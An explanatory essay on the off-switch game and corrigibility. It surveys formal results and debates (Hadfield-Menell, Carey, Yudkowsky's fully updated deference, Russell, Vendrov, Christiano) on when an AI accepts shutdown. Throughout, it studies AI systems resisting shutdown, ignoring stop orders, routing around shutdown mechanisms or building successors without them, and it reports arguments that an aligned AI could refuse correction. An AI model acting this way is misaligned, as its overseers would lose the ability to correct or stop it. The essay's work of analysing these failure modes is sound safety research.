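Suppose μ and σ are both 10. With a careful adult whose τ is 1, the gain is about 2.42 and the loss 1.63, so waiting is worth about 0.8 more than acting. With a toddler whose τ is 100, the gain is about 0.25 and the loss 4.75, so waiting is worth about 4.5 less. A car more certain of the way to school would have a smaller σ and even less reason to consult the toddler. If the robot is certain what the plan is worth, σ is 0, and waiting can at best match the better of acting and switching off.

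People's mistakes may not follow this formula, and a robot's beliefs need not follow a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. It follows from their analysis that the robot prefers waiting to acting when

$$p_-\,r_-\,|e_-|\;>\;p_+\,(1-r_+)\,e_+$$

On the left, $p_-$ is the probability that the plan is bad, $r_-$ is the probability that she stops a bad plan, and $|e_-|$ is the average harm a bad plan does. On the right, $p_+$ is the probability that the plan is good, $1-r_+$ is the probability that she stops a good plan, and $e_+$ is the average benefit of a good plan. The robot waits if the harm it expects her to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects her to block. It compares waiting with switching itself off in a similar way.

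This condition is much weaker than perfect rationality. A person who makes many mistakes can still be worth asking if bad plans are common or very harmful. But the robot has to estimate every quantity in the condition, including how reliable the person is.

### Misheard answers

Even if Alice is perfectly rational, that doesn't help if Rob mishears her answer, as he might if a poor connection made "no" sound like "yes". Neth points out that Alice might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons.

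Take the second hotel case again, where Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Let ε be the probability that the answer is misleading, whichever answer is the right one. If Alice wants the hotel, which has a probability of 0.9, Rob books it only when the answer comes through correctly. If she doesn't, Rob books it only by mistake, and she loses 5 on average. Asking is therefore worth

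$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\,\varepsilon$$

Booking without asking is worth 40, so asking is worth less than booking once ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth gives the same threshold. He also says that asking is worth slightly less than 40 when ε is 2%, and the formula gives 39.68.

How many errors Rob can tolerate depends heavily on how confident it already is:

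| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if answers are never wrong | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

In Russell's original example, Rob would still ask if nearly one answer in three were wrong. In the last row, one wrong answer in 9,000 would be enough to stop it from asking. As Neth notes, for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob won't ask.

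Neth argues against solving this by programming Rob to assume that people's answers are always accurate. A robot with such a poor model of human psychology would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing the board game Diplomacy, where players have to work out who is bluffing. Depending on how the robot is trained, designers may not be able to control this belief. Even if they could, making Rob ask Alice would not make her answers more accurate.

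### Deferring and doing good

Slides from a talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list two theorems about the off-switch game. One is that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and the other is that the robot is provably beneficial. Either claim can fail without the other.

Whether Rob asks depends on how reliable Rob *believes* Alice's answers are. Whether she is better off depends on how reliable they actually are. In the second hotel case, suppose Rob is right about the hotel but may be wrong about her answers. On average, she gets:

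| | Her answers are always right | One answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rob thinks they are always right, so it asks | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| Rob thinks one in ten is wrong, so it books | 40 | 40 |

A robot with too much faith in Alice defers and leaves her worse off than if it had simply booked the room.

Rob may also be wrong about the hotel. Suppose Alice can't stand the noise from its rooftop bar, and the true range is −90 to 10. Booking without asking then leaves her 40 worse off on average. If her answers are always right, asking gains her 0.5 on average, even though Rob still expects it to gain her 40.5. Deferring to a reliable person protects her against the robot's mistakes about the plan, which is the main attraction of an off switch, but not against mistakes about her that lead the robot not to ask.

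*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same distinction over a series of orders. At each step, the human gives an order, and the robot may obey or do something else. She knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, such as its speed or cost, but she sometimes gives a bad order. The robot uses her orders to learn what she cares about.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, given all the human's orders so far. They prove that the second robot never does worse on average, because it can always choose to obey. They also prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, it sometimes disobeys, and on average she does better as a result.

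That average is correct only if the robot's prior and its model of her mistakes are correct. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model omitted some of the features she cared about. This robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse for her than a robot that only followed orders, a loss they call "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer. It made the robot more obedient, and in the long run the robot still learned to do as well as possible.

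They suggest a way for a robot to detect when its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys for an initial period, the first ten orders in their simulation, and works out for each order whether it would have obeyed had that order been the first it received. They show that a robot which adopts the values that make the person's orders most probable should nearly always obey a first order. If the robot finds that it would often have refused, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

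Designers could also get more deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who each give the robot a noisy report of what they want. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful to its customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness even more when it had many actions to choose from, because it needed to know which one to propose.

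### Learning the answer and acting on it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their theorem by analogy with a well-known result on the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who can learn something for free before choosing should never expect to do worse by learning it. In symbols,

$$\sum_{E}P(E)\,\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f]$$

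The right side is the expected utility of choosing the best option *f* now. The left side is the expected utility of first learning which of several events *E* is true and then choosing the best option given *E*. The left side can't be smaller, because after learning *E* you can still pick the option you would have picked without it.

But deferring to Alice is different from learning what she thinks. If Rob defers, it can't hear "no" and book anyway. When one answer in 50 is misleading, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking is worth 40. Listening and then choosing freely is also worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since Rob loses nothing by listening, but it means Alice can't use the off switch to stop Rob.

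Neth also argues that real AI systems may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem, and so may not even want to listen. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but designers might prefer an agent that pays special attention to the worst possible outcome. Lara Buchak has developed such a theory, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well.

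A cautious robot might weight each gain over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. Suppose it is 95% sure that Alice will like a hotel, which is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Booking scores −10 + 0.95² × 20, or about 8.05. Now suppose the robot can ask her first, but one answer in ten is wrong. If it books only after a "yes", it has a 0.995 chance of avoiding the loss and a 0.855 chance of a successful booking, so asking scores −10 + 0.995² × 10 + 0.855² × 10, or about 7.2. The robot would not book after a "no", even though about two thirds of noes would be wrong, so it prefers not to ask. An expected-utility maximiser would be willing to ask, although it would book whatever she said.

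Neth mentions another alternative, an agent that doesn't assign exact probabilities when it has too little information to justify them. Such an agent may also avoid free information.

However, these decision rules alone don't undermine Theorem 1. In the original game, waiting yields at least as much as acting or stopping, whatever the plan is worth. So a robot will be willing to wait, however cautious it is, as long as it never prefers an option that is sometimes worse and never better. The choice of decision rule starts to matter when the human's answer might be misleading, as in the cautious robot's case.

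Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth gives two reasons why an AI system might doubt this. One is that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard in general, and later work showed that even approximating it is NP-hard. The other reason is that any agent is a physical system and can malfunction. According to Neth, any probability of updating wrongly, however small, means that in some situation an expected-utility maximiser should turn down free information.

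Suppose Rob always hears Alice correctly but thinks there is a 2% chance that a fault will make it conclude the opposite of what she says. The calculation is the same as for a 2% error in hearing. Asking is worth 39.68, so Rob books without asking.

The argument from computational difficulty has limited force because NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a robot that only has to update on a "yes" or "no" about a hotel may find it easy. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, for instance because her switch cuts the power, Rob doesn't need to update at all. The possibility of a malfunction is harder to dismiss when the robot makes the final choice itself.

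### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. This assumption is likely to fail for the systems people worry about most, since a very capable AI might have more sensors than we do and process information much faster. Garber and colleagues study the game when each side knows something the other doesn't. They keep the human rational and give both sides the same payoff.

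In their main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

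| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but now legacy code also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3. The average payoff rises to 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the pair can do. This optimal policy has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational human half the time.

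Because the assistant asks only about modern code, she also learns from the question which code it has. She couldn't learn this from the question if the assistant asked every time.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything useful that the assistant knows. The original game meets this condition. If the human has no useful information of her own, the assistant never needs to ask.

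We might expect that giving the human more information would always move the pair towards deference, but it doesn't. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the assistant always asks. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees otherwise, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. The full number helps her judge code B, but only if she knows the assistant is asking about code B, which she can infer because it never asks about code A.

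Keeping the assistant ignorant can also backfire by making it ask less often. In another example, a programmer's assistant may try to fix all the bugs in her code, which helps novices but can get in an expert's way. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few.

If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, giving the assistant more possible messages makes it defer less often in some games, and giving the human fewer has the same effect in others.

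In all these games, extra information or communication never lowers the payoff the pair can achieve when they coordinate perfectly. But if the human doesn't consider why the assistant has asked her, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

By construction, an assistant that avoids the off switch in these examples does what is best according to the shared payoff. The results show that deferring to the human isn't always the most beneficial choice, but they don't show the assistant doing harm. Garber and colleagues argue that people should still be concerned, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. For example, a woman might want the final say over what runs on her own computer, even if she would sometimes choose badly. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such situations arise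 in practice.

### Is this a fair way to treat a simple model?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that they never meant the game to be realistic. They wanted it to be "as simple as possible" while still giving results that generalise, and they compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people also use to think about far more complicated situations than the original story. They mention several possible additions, including a cost for disabling the switch, a human who is unsure what the robot is planning, and a second human.

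*The Off-Switch Game* also names several of the limits that later work explores. A footnote says that the human and the robot may know different things. The conclusion notes that the robot makes only one decision, and lists the case where the robot's model is wrong as future work. It adds that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. Some of the later criticism comes from the same researchers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell co-wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?*, and Russell co-wrote the paper on private information.

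This is a good defence of the paper. The game shows how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to accept correction, which a machine with a fixed objective would usually lack. None of the later results refutes that. But the defence doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the theorem for a particular robot, because a simple model doesn't establish whether the effect is strong enough to persist once the omitted complications are included. In the hotel examples, the robot tolerates errors anywhere from 31% to 0.01% of the time.

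Neth considers the objection that real systems might defer in almost every case, and replies that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic. He borrows another example from Russell, in which a machine finds a way to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would approve and thinks their answers might be misleading, it may go ahead without asking. Neth also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. But he doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail to defer, and in the hotel formula, that depends on the robot's confidence as well as on how often people mislead it.

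Neth agrees that it makes sense for a robot with a reasonable prior to ignore a person who is probably wrong, as the car should ignore the toddler. But if the robot's prior is strange, the same reasoning could lead it to ignore people who are right. Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences exactly, because the robot would defer to people whatever it believed about their preferences. Once people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior over those preferences, which is probably just as hard to specify.

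## What happens when the agent's model of human values is wrong

If a robot's deference depends on its prior over human preferences, a mistake in that prior, or elsewhere in its model of what people value, could make the off switch useless just when people need it. Carey uses a series of small games to show how this can happen. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an agent that will end up with the wrong values has a reason to resist correction even while it is still unsure what the right ones are.

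### One wrong sign

In the games, the robot's safe action is worth 1 to the human and its risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ. In one case in ten, the robot's formula for the risky action has the wrong sign, 2 + 52θ, and the robot doesn't consider that the formula might be wrong.

The human begins by ordering one of the two actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. This works well if the robot has the right formula, because the risky action is best when θ is 0 and the safe one is best when θ is 1, so her order reveals θ. But under the faulty formula, the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it looks best whatever θ is. When she orders the safe action, the robot treats the order as one of her rare mistakes and ignores it.

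In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty formula and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and her average is negative whatever orders she gives. Even if a robot with the right formula always makes the best choice, the average is −1.05.

Carey then gives her a second chance. After the robot has chosen the risky action, but before it does any harm, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. This doesn't help if the robot still decides for itself whether to obey. It thinks going ahead is worth at least 2, so it assumes the order is another slip.

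This is consistent with the off-switch theorem. A robot has an incentive to wait when it thinks its plan might be bad, and the faulty robot gives that a probability of 0, so it has no such incentive. If it also thinks the human would mistakenly stop a good plan one time in 200, waiting slightly lowers its expected payoff, by 0.14 for a plan it expects to yield 28 on average.

As Carey explains, the false premise is that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. The off-switch theorem and Milli and colleagues' similar theorem about obedience both rely on this premise. The robot starts with the right prior over θ, but it is also certain of a formula that is wrong. The formula implies that the human would give the same orders whatever θ is, so the robot learns nothing about θ from her orders and its beliefs never approach the truth.

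### Making shutdown automatic

As one repair, Carey considers a robot that automatically shuts down when ordered to, knows this about itself, and otherwise reasons as before. The human can order the safe action, then order shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one. A robot with the right formula obeys the first order, which is worth 1. A faulty robot tries the risky action and shuts down when ordered, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

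She can raise the average further, to 1.45, by letting the risky action go ahead when θ is 0. That is 2.5 more than without the automatic response, because she can now prevent every loss of 50.

But this works only if the robot can't avoid her shutdown order. The next game adds a detour that leads to the same risky outcome without giving her a chance to order shutdown. The faulty robot expects her to order shutdown by mistake now and then, so it takes the detour, and the loss is 2.5 again.

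Designers could try rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down every time, even when its model of human values is right, and the human gets nothing. A subtler method is utility indifference, which Armstrong applied to an agent whose programmers replace its utility function. It gives the robot exactly as much reward for shutting down as the robot would have expected from carrying on.

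A comment in the online discussion *why corrigibility is hard and important iabied resources* illustrates the method with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a transmitter with a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral and adjusts his pay so that he loses nothing. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when she presses it, he gets an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to want the button pressed or left alone. The commenter thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of changing an agent's goal without giving it an incentive to control the button.

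Carey's games show why Bob's indifference may not be enough. Suppose his torch is dead, and he could reach the bridge a minute sooner with the battery from Alice's transmitter. He gains £1 by taking it and loses nothing, since he doesn't care whether she can press the button. Similarly, if the detour is slightly worse for the robot than the direct route, the robot takes the direct route and the human can shut it down. If the detour is slightly better, perhaps because the robot can use parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else, the robot takes the detour and the human again loses on average.

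Carey also considers adjusting the robot's reward so that it is always exactly indifferent between the two routes. Its preferences then no longer determine what it does. The designers could let the human decide whenever the robot is indifferent, but she would then have to decide everything that affects the chance of a shutdown, which would leave little point in having an autonomous robot. Carey leaves the problem unsolved. The same difficulty arises if the robot can remove its own shutdown mechanism or build a successor without one.

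### What the games establish

Carey chose numbers that make the human lose. With the same payoffs and no automatic shutdown, the human would come out ahead if the wrong sign occurred in fewer than about 6% of cases, so the games don't estimate how dangerous real value learners are. But a robot with the faulty formula ignores the human no matter how rare such robots are, and Carey notes that an incorrect prior or discount rate can cause the same problem.

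Checks on the robot's model may miss such errors. Carey describes an error that would go undetected during the trial period of obedience proposed by Milli and colleagues. Suppose a robot's software records "shut down" and "pause" as the same action, and always carries out that action by pausing. During the trial, the operator orders a shutdown every evening. The robot correctly predicts the recorded action each time, so its model seems perfect. When the trial ends and the robot starts to choose for itself, it pauses every evening and never shuts down.

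Designers could make the robot uncertain about its formula too, which would help in this game. A robot that gave a 10% probability to having the wrong sign would have a reason to listen when the human ordered it to stop. Carey objects that designers would have to do this for everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so they would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors.

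### The sixth option

The robot in the sign game was certain of a false belief. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that are uncertain about the utility function itself. It appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment.

The article begins with the case for expecting such an agent to accept shutdown. It uses three abstract utility functions, which we can replace with three hypotheses about what the owners of a large estate want: woodland, farmland or a lake. The AI managing the estate initially gives each hypothesis equal probability. It comes to favour woodland and starts planting trees, but the owners run for the off switch. The AI concludes that they don't want woodland and gives farmland and the lake a probability of one half each.

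Suppose the AI scores 100 if it gives the owners exactly what they want and 50 if it gives them a half-and-half mixture. If it shuts down, the owners will do the work themselves, less well, and score 60.

| What the AI does | Score if they want farmland | Score if they want a lake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on planting trees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to farmland | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to a lake | 0 | 100 | 50 |
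| Makes half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the estate to the owners | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Shutting down is the best of the five, even though the AI is much better at landscaping than the owners. They know which kind of landscape they want, and it doesn't. Arbital gives the general condition as

$$\tfrac12\,U_2(u_\Delta)+\tfrac12\,U_3(u_\Delta)\;<\;\tfrac12\,U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12\,U_3(v_3)$$

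Here $U_2$ and $U_3$ are the two utility functions not yet ruled out, and $u_\Delta$ is the outcome if the AI does what is best on average given its current uncertainty. The outcomes $v_2$ and $v_3$ are what people would bring about on their own if $U_2$ or $U_3$, respectively, were correct.

The more possibilities remain, the easier it is for people to do better than the AI's compromise. With ten equally likely uses for the estate, giving each a tenth of the land would score 10, so the AI should defer to owners who would score only 11. This holds only if no compromise does well under every candidate. If the AI thinks people want either as many paperclips as possible or as many staples as possible, then filling half the universe with each will probably score higher than anything people would do by themselves.

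Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, finds out whether the owners want farmland or a lake, and makes whichever they want. If finding out lowers the score by 1 point, this option scores 99 in either case, so the AI prefers it to shutting down.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), whether an agent defers depends on its own uncertainty, the human's reliability, and where else it can learn what it needs to know. The off-switch game leaves out the third condition, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged.

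The score of 60 may be unfair to the owners, since they would probably repair the AI and switch it back on. If the AI expected this to happen within a week, shutting down might be worth nearly as much as staying on. But it would also have to expect the repaired version to make the farmland or the lake nearly as well as it could itself. It would not expect this if it thought the owners were about to give that version a different set of candidates.

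### Why future learning matters now

The sixth option seems good for the owners if the landscape they want is among the AI's candidates, but it can leave them worse off if it isn't. Suppose they want the estate left as wild moorland, which the AI hasn't included. The AI watches them, asks questions, and eventually settles on the candidate that best fits their behaviour, say farmland. The owners would have been much better off if the AI had shut down.

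Yudkowsky uses *T* for the utility function an agent would have after learning everything it reasonably could. Some uncertainty may remain at that point. An agent that can't reduce its uncertainty any further gives each candidate its final probability $P(i)$ and maximises the average:

$$T=\sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

This is a single utility function that no longer changes. From then on, the agent has no more reason to defer than if its designers had written *T* into it at the start.

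The agent can resist shutdown before then. In the estate example, the AI doesn't yet know whether *T* will favour farmland or a lake, but it knows that either way it will score 99 by staying on and 60 by shutting down, so it can already choose to stay on.

Yudkowsky's more general argument starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a predictable direction. If we can predict that an AI will eventually want to run the world without human interference, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too and will act accordingly now. He concludes that we should expect it to be only as corrigible as an AI that had *T* from the beginning.

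Scott Alexander retells the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) In his story, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. The humans ask it to shut down, pointing out that it isn't sure about the colour and that a universe run by humans would contain plenty of whatever colour they like best. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, and they tell it red. Since the colour was all it was unsure about, it then kills them and makes red paperclips.

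### Uncertainty that never goes away

If the trouble comes from the agent expecting to learn, designers might try to make it believe that it can't, but Arbital argues that this would undermine its reasons for deferring. In the estate example, the AI accepts shutdown because it thinks the owners will make farmland if farmland is right and a lake if a lake is right, so it can learn which is right by watching them. If the owners would do the same thing in both cases, and this was fairly good under both utility functions, the AI could probably find something even better under both and do that instead. And if the right utility function has no connection with what people do, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

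*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* draws a related distinction. However unsure an agent is about its utility function, it acts as though it had a fixed one if it doesn't expect any observation to change its beliefs. An agent is cautious only as long as it expects to learn something, and the post measures this by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{t+m}\,\|\,P_t)\big]$$

where $P_t$ is the agent's present distribution over utility functions and $P_{t+m}$ is its distribution *m* steps later. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the earlier distribution approximates the later one. The post's author cites a theorem that, for one kind of agent, this quantity falls to zero fairly quickly. Designers would therefore need the agent to have a good grasp of the right utility function by the time it stops learning. The grasp need not be perfect. A commenter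 remarks that a household robot doesn't have to discover the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans the house fairly regularly.

Yudkowsky would like an AI that sees people rushing to the off switch to conclude instead that its whole way of learning about values leads to the wrong answer. It is hard to see how to build this in, because an AI whose model allows for that possibility just treats the people running as more evidence, updates on it, and trusts the result. He compares the belief he has in mind to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is evidence that he should have chosen the other. Yudkowsky hopes that decision theories that can handle this puzzle might also describe an AI that expects its own conclusions about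 values to be wrong and therefore finds shutting down the best choice, but he offers this only as a direction for research.

A more ordinary form of self-doubt might help. If the AI assigned a one-in-a-billion chance to the owners objecting to farmland, and they then objected in obvious terror, it could reasonably suspect that what they really wanted was missing from its hypotheses. It could then add moorland and keep learning. People often do this, but Bayesian updating over a fixed pool of hypotheses does not include such a step. Designers would have to add a rule for when to suspect the pool and what to put in it. Adding moorland might not be enough if the agent could still misread the evidence for it.

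### Whether the agent ends up close to our values

The argument is alarming only if *T* differs from what people value. Yudkowsky says that if designers knew how to write an evidence model that led reliably from the available data to people's real values, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed. They could even make it careful by telling it true facts, for instance that it would do better to wait another month before attempting anything large.

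Not every difference between *T* and human values leads to conflict. Arbital lists several exceptions. Two utility functions may disagree about poor outcomes but agree on the best one. The AI may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. It may expect people to be satisfied enough with its plans not to interfere, or it may expect to lose more by fighting them than by giving way. But Yudkowsky thinks that for any evidence model people know how to write down, *T* would probably be very far from human values. He wrote that as of 2017, critics had immediately found fatal flaws in every formal proposal. He was assessing the proposals made by then and did not prove that every possible one would fail.

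Russell disagreed with him in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He replied to the sixth option that staying on and watching people is itself a plan, which the AI can propose to them like any other. If staying on might block a railway line or use up scarce resources, the AI should be unsure whether people would allow it, and so it should ask. If staying on is certain to be harmless, Russell sees nothing to worry about.

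This reply works if the AI's candidates include reasons why people might not want it to stay on, but in the estate example they don't. A running AI is useful under every candidate, so the AI can treat an objection to its staying on only as evidence about farmland and lakes. Russell would presumably want a richer set of candidates. He says that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, for instance by assuming that people want the universe filled with paperclips and leaving only the colour uncertain.

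Russell adds that the prior need not contain the exact truth. If it contains a utility function close enough to the right one that an AI maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still do far better than they would alone. Alexander had written that the argument against deference applies equally to a utility function that is only 0.1% wrong. The two claims are compatible because Russell measures error by the outcome of maximising the function, and a function that is nearly right by another measure can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, a function that matched the preferences of the estate's owners about every field and hedge, but left out the tenants, might lead the AI to demolish the tenants' cottages.

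Alexander suggested that value learning only replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. Russell replied that writing an algorithm for square roots, and proving it correct, is real progress for someone who has to find the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But if the rule leads to the wrong values, he says, the AI is no more corrigible for having learned them from people. Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky's disagreement comes down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

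### The case that the objection is weak

Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is not a strong reason to reject utility uncertainty. He reads Yudkowsky's example as giving the true human utility function a probability of zero, which anyone who favours utility uncertainty would agree is fatal. A prior can avoid this, for example by giving some probability to every computable utility function. An agent using such a prior might need an impossible amount of computing power, but that is a different problem from fully updated deference.

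Vendrov considers what remains of the objection if the true function is among the candidates. The AI then refuses to shut down because it thinks that doing so would leave people worse off by their own standards. If it is right, people have no reason to want it to shut down. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake, and he expects AI systems to make fewer mistakes as they become more capable. The AI's code may still contain errors, but this is a problem for almost any approach to alignment. Competition may also favour AI systems that are good at getting things done over ones that have accurate beliefs. Vendrov takes this second worry more seriously, but he points out that it has little to do with deference. He doesn't claim to have shown that utility uncertainty will work, and he accepts that it leaves most of the difficulty in the prior and the updating.

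This argument shows that Yudkowsky's objection adds little for someone who already grants a correct evidence model. But a model that includes the true utility function among its candidates can still have the wrong likelihoods, as it did for the agent that read protests as bluff. An agent with wrong likelihoods has made no mistake by the standards of its own evidence model, and greater intelligence won't correct them if the wrong explanation predicts people's behaviour just as well as the right one, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

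Christiano regards the fully updated deference argument as sound but limited. In his view, it shows that uncertainty about utility does not by itself make an agent corrigible once the agent has taken in all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a way of learning values that would give the right answer with unlimited data, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. Many researchers hope corrigibility will let them avoid solving this problem, but utility uncertainty can't provide the kind of corrigibility they are hoping for.

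Christiano is more optimistic about agents that are still far from having all the evidence. In conversation, he understood Russell to think that goal inference may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might advance fast enough to give people, at every stage, a prior good enough for the AI systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the method has to work only for a short time, or if AI systems can do much of the cognitive science. He also thinks an agent might learn that people want to be able to correct it without learning everything else they value. In that case, fully updated deference might not be much of a problem, but it isn't clear that uncertainty about utility would be the main reason the agent accepts correction.

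Christiano is less worried than Yudkowsky that an AI would kill everyone because it was honestly unsure what people want. He thinks this is very unlikely, since people obviously don't want to be killed. This is a reasonable point against examples like the paperclips, but it doesn't cover an agent like Carey's robot, which could know what people want and still maximise the wrong formula.

### Whether a correct learner should defer at all

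Some people question whether an agent with the right values should let itself be switched off. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* is not greatly troubled by the problem of fully updated deference, but rejects utility uncertainty for superintelligent AI because of other problems. If those problems somehow disappeared, the commenter thinks it would be fine for the AI to be "aligned but not corrigible", maximising expected utility even though it would prevent people from shutting it down.

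The self-driving car carrying a toddler is a small example of this case, since nobody wants the child to be able to switch the car off. An agent that had really learned what people want would know how much they want a say in what happens to them, and would give them that say wherever they would want it on reflection.

Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI would be aligned. In Alexander's terms, it would be a successful "Sovereign", an AI so good that nobody ever needs to stop it. But corrigibility is for the stage when people don't know whether they have succeeded. An AI that has learned human values correctly and one that has learned them badly would both resist shutdown because they expect to do more good by staying on, so people couldn't tell from the refusal which kind they had. Yudkowsky warns that if the designers left out a single line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

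The disagreement is therefore largely about whether designers can assume that their evidence model is correct. If they can, Vendrov and the commenter are right that an agent's refusal to shut down does no harm. Carey and Yudkowsky ask what happens if the designers have made a mistake, and a theorem that assumes they haven't doesn't cover that case. Russell's position lies between these, since he expects designers to get the model nearly right. Neither the off-switch theorem nor Yudkowsky's argument shows whether they can, because that depends on the particular evidence model.

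### Yudkowsky's own ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent has an explicit distribution over utility functions, maximises expected utility, and foresees how its own beliefs will develop. The agent must also be able to avoid shutdown without losing too much expected utility. The argument does not cover an AI that lacks these features, which might be easier to correct or might resist correction for other reasons.

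It isn't clear how to give a modern AI such a distribution. Alexander points out that developers train neural networks by rewarding good results, and that this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about values. Yudkowsky agrees, saying that nobody knows how to get such a system to go outside and check the color of snow, then make staples if it is purple and paperclips otherwise. Russell replies that this is a limitation of deep learning, not of AI in general. He cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky grants that developers can make such a program pursue a simple goal in a world they fully understand, like a board game, but he doubts that they could direct it at actual paperclips rather than at webcam images of paperclips.

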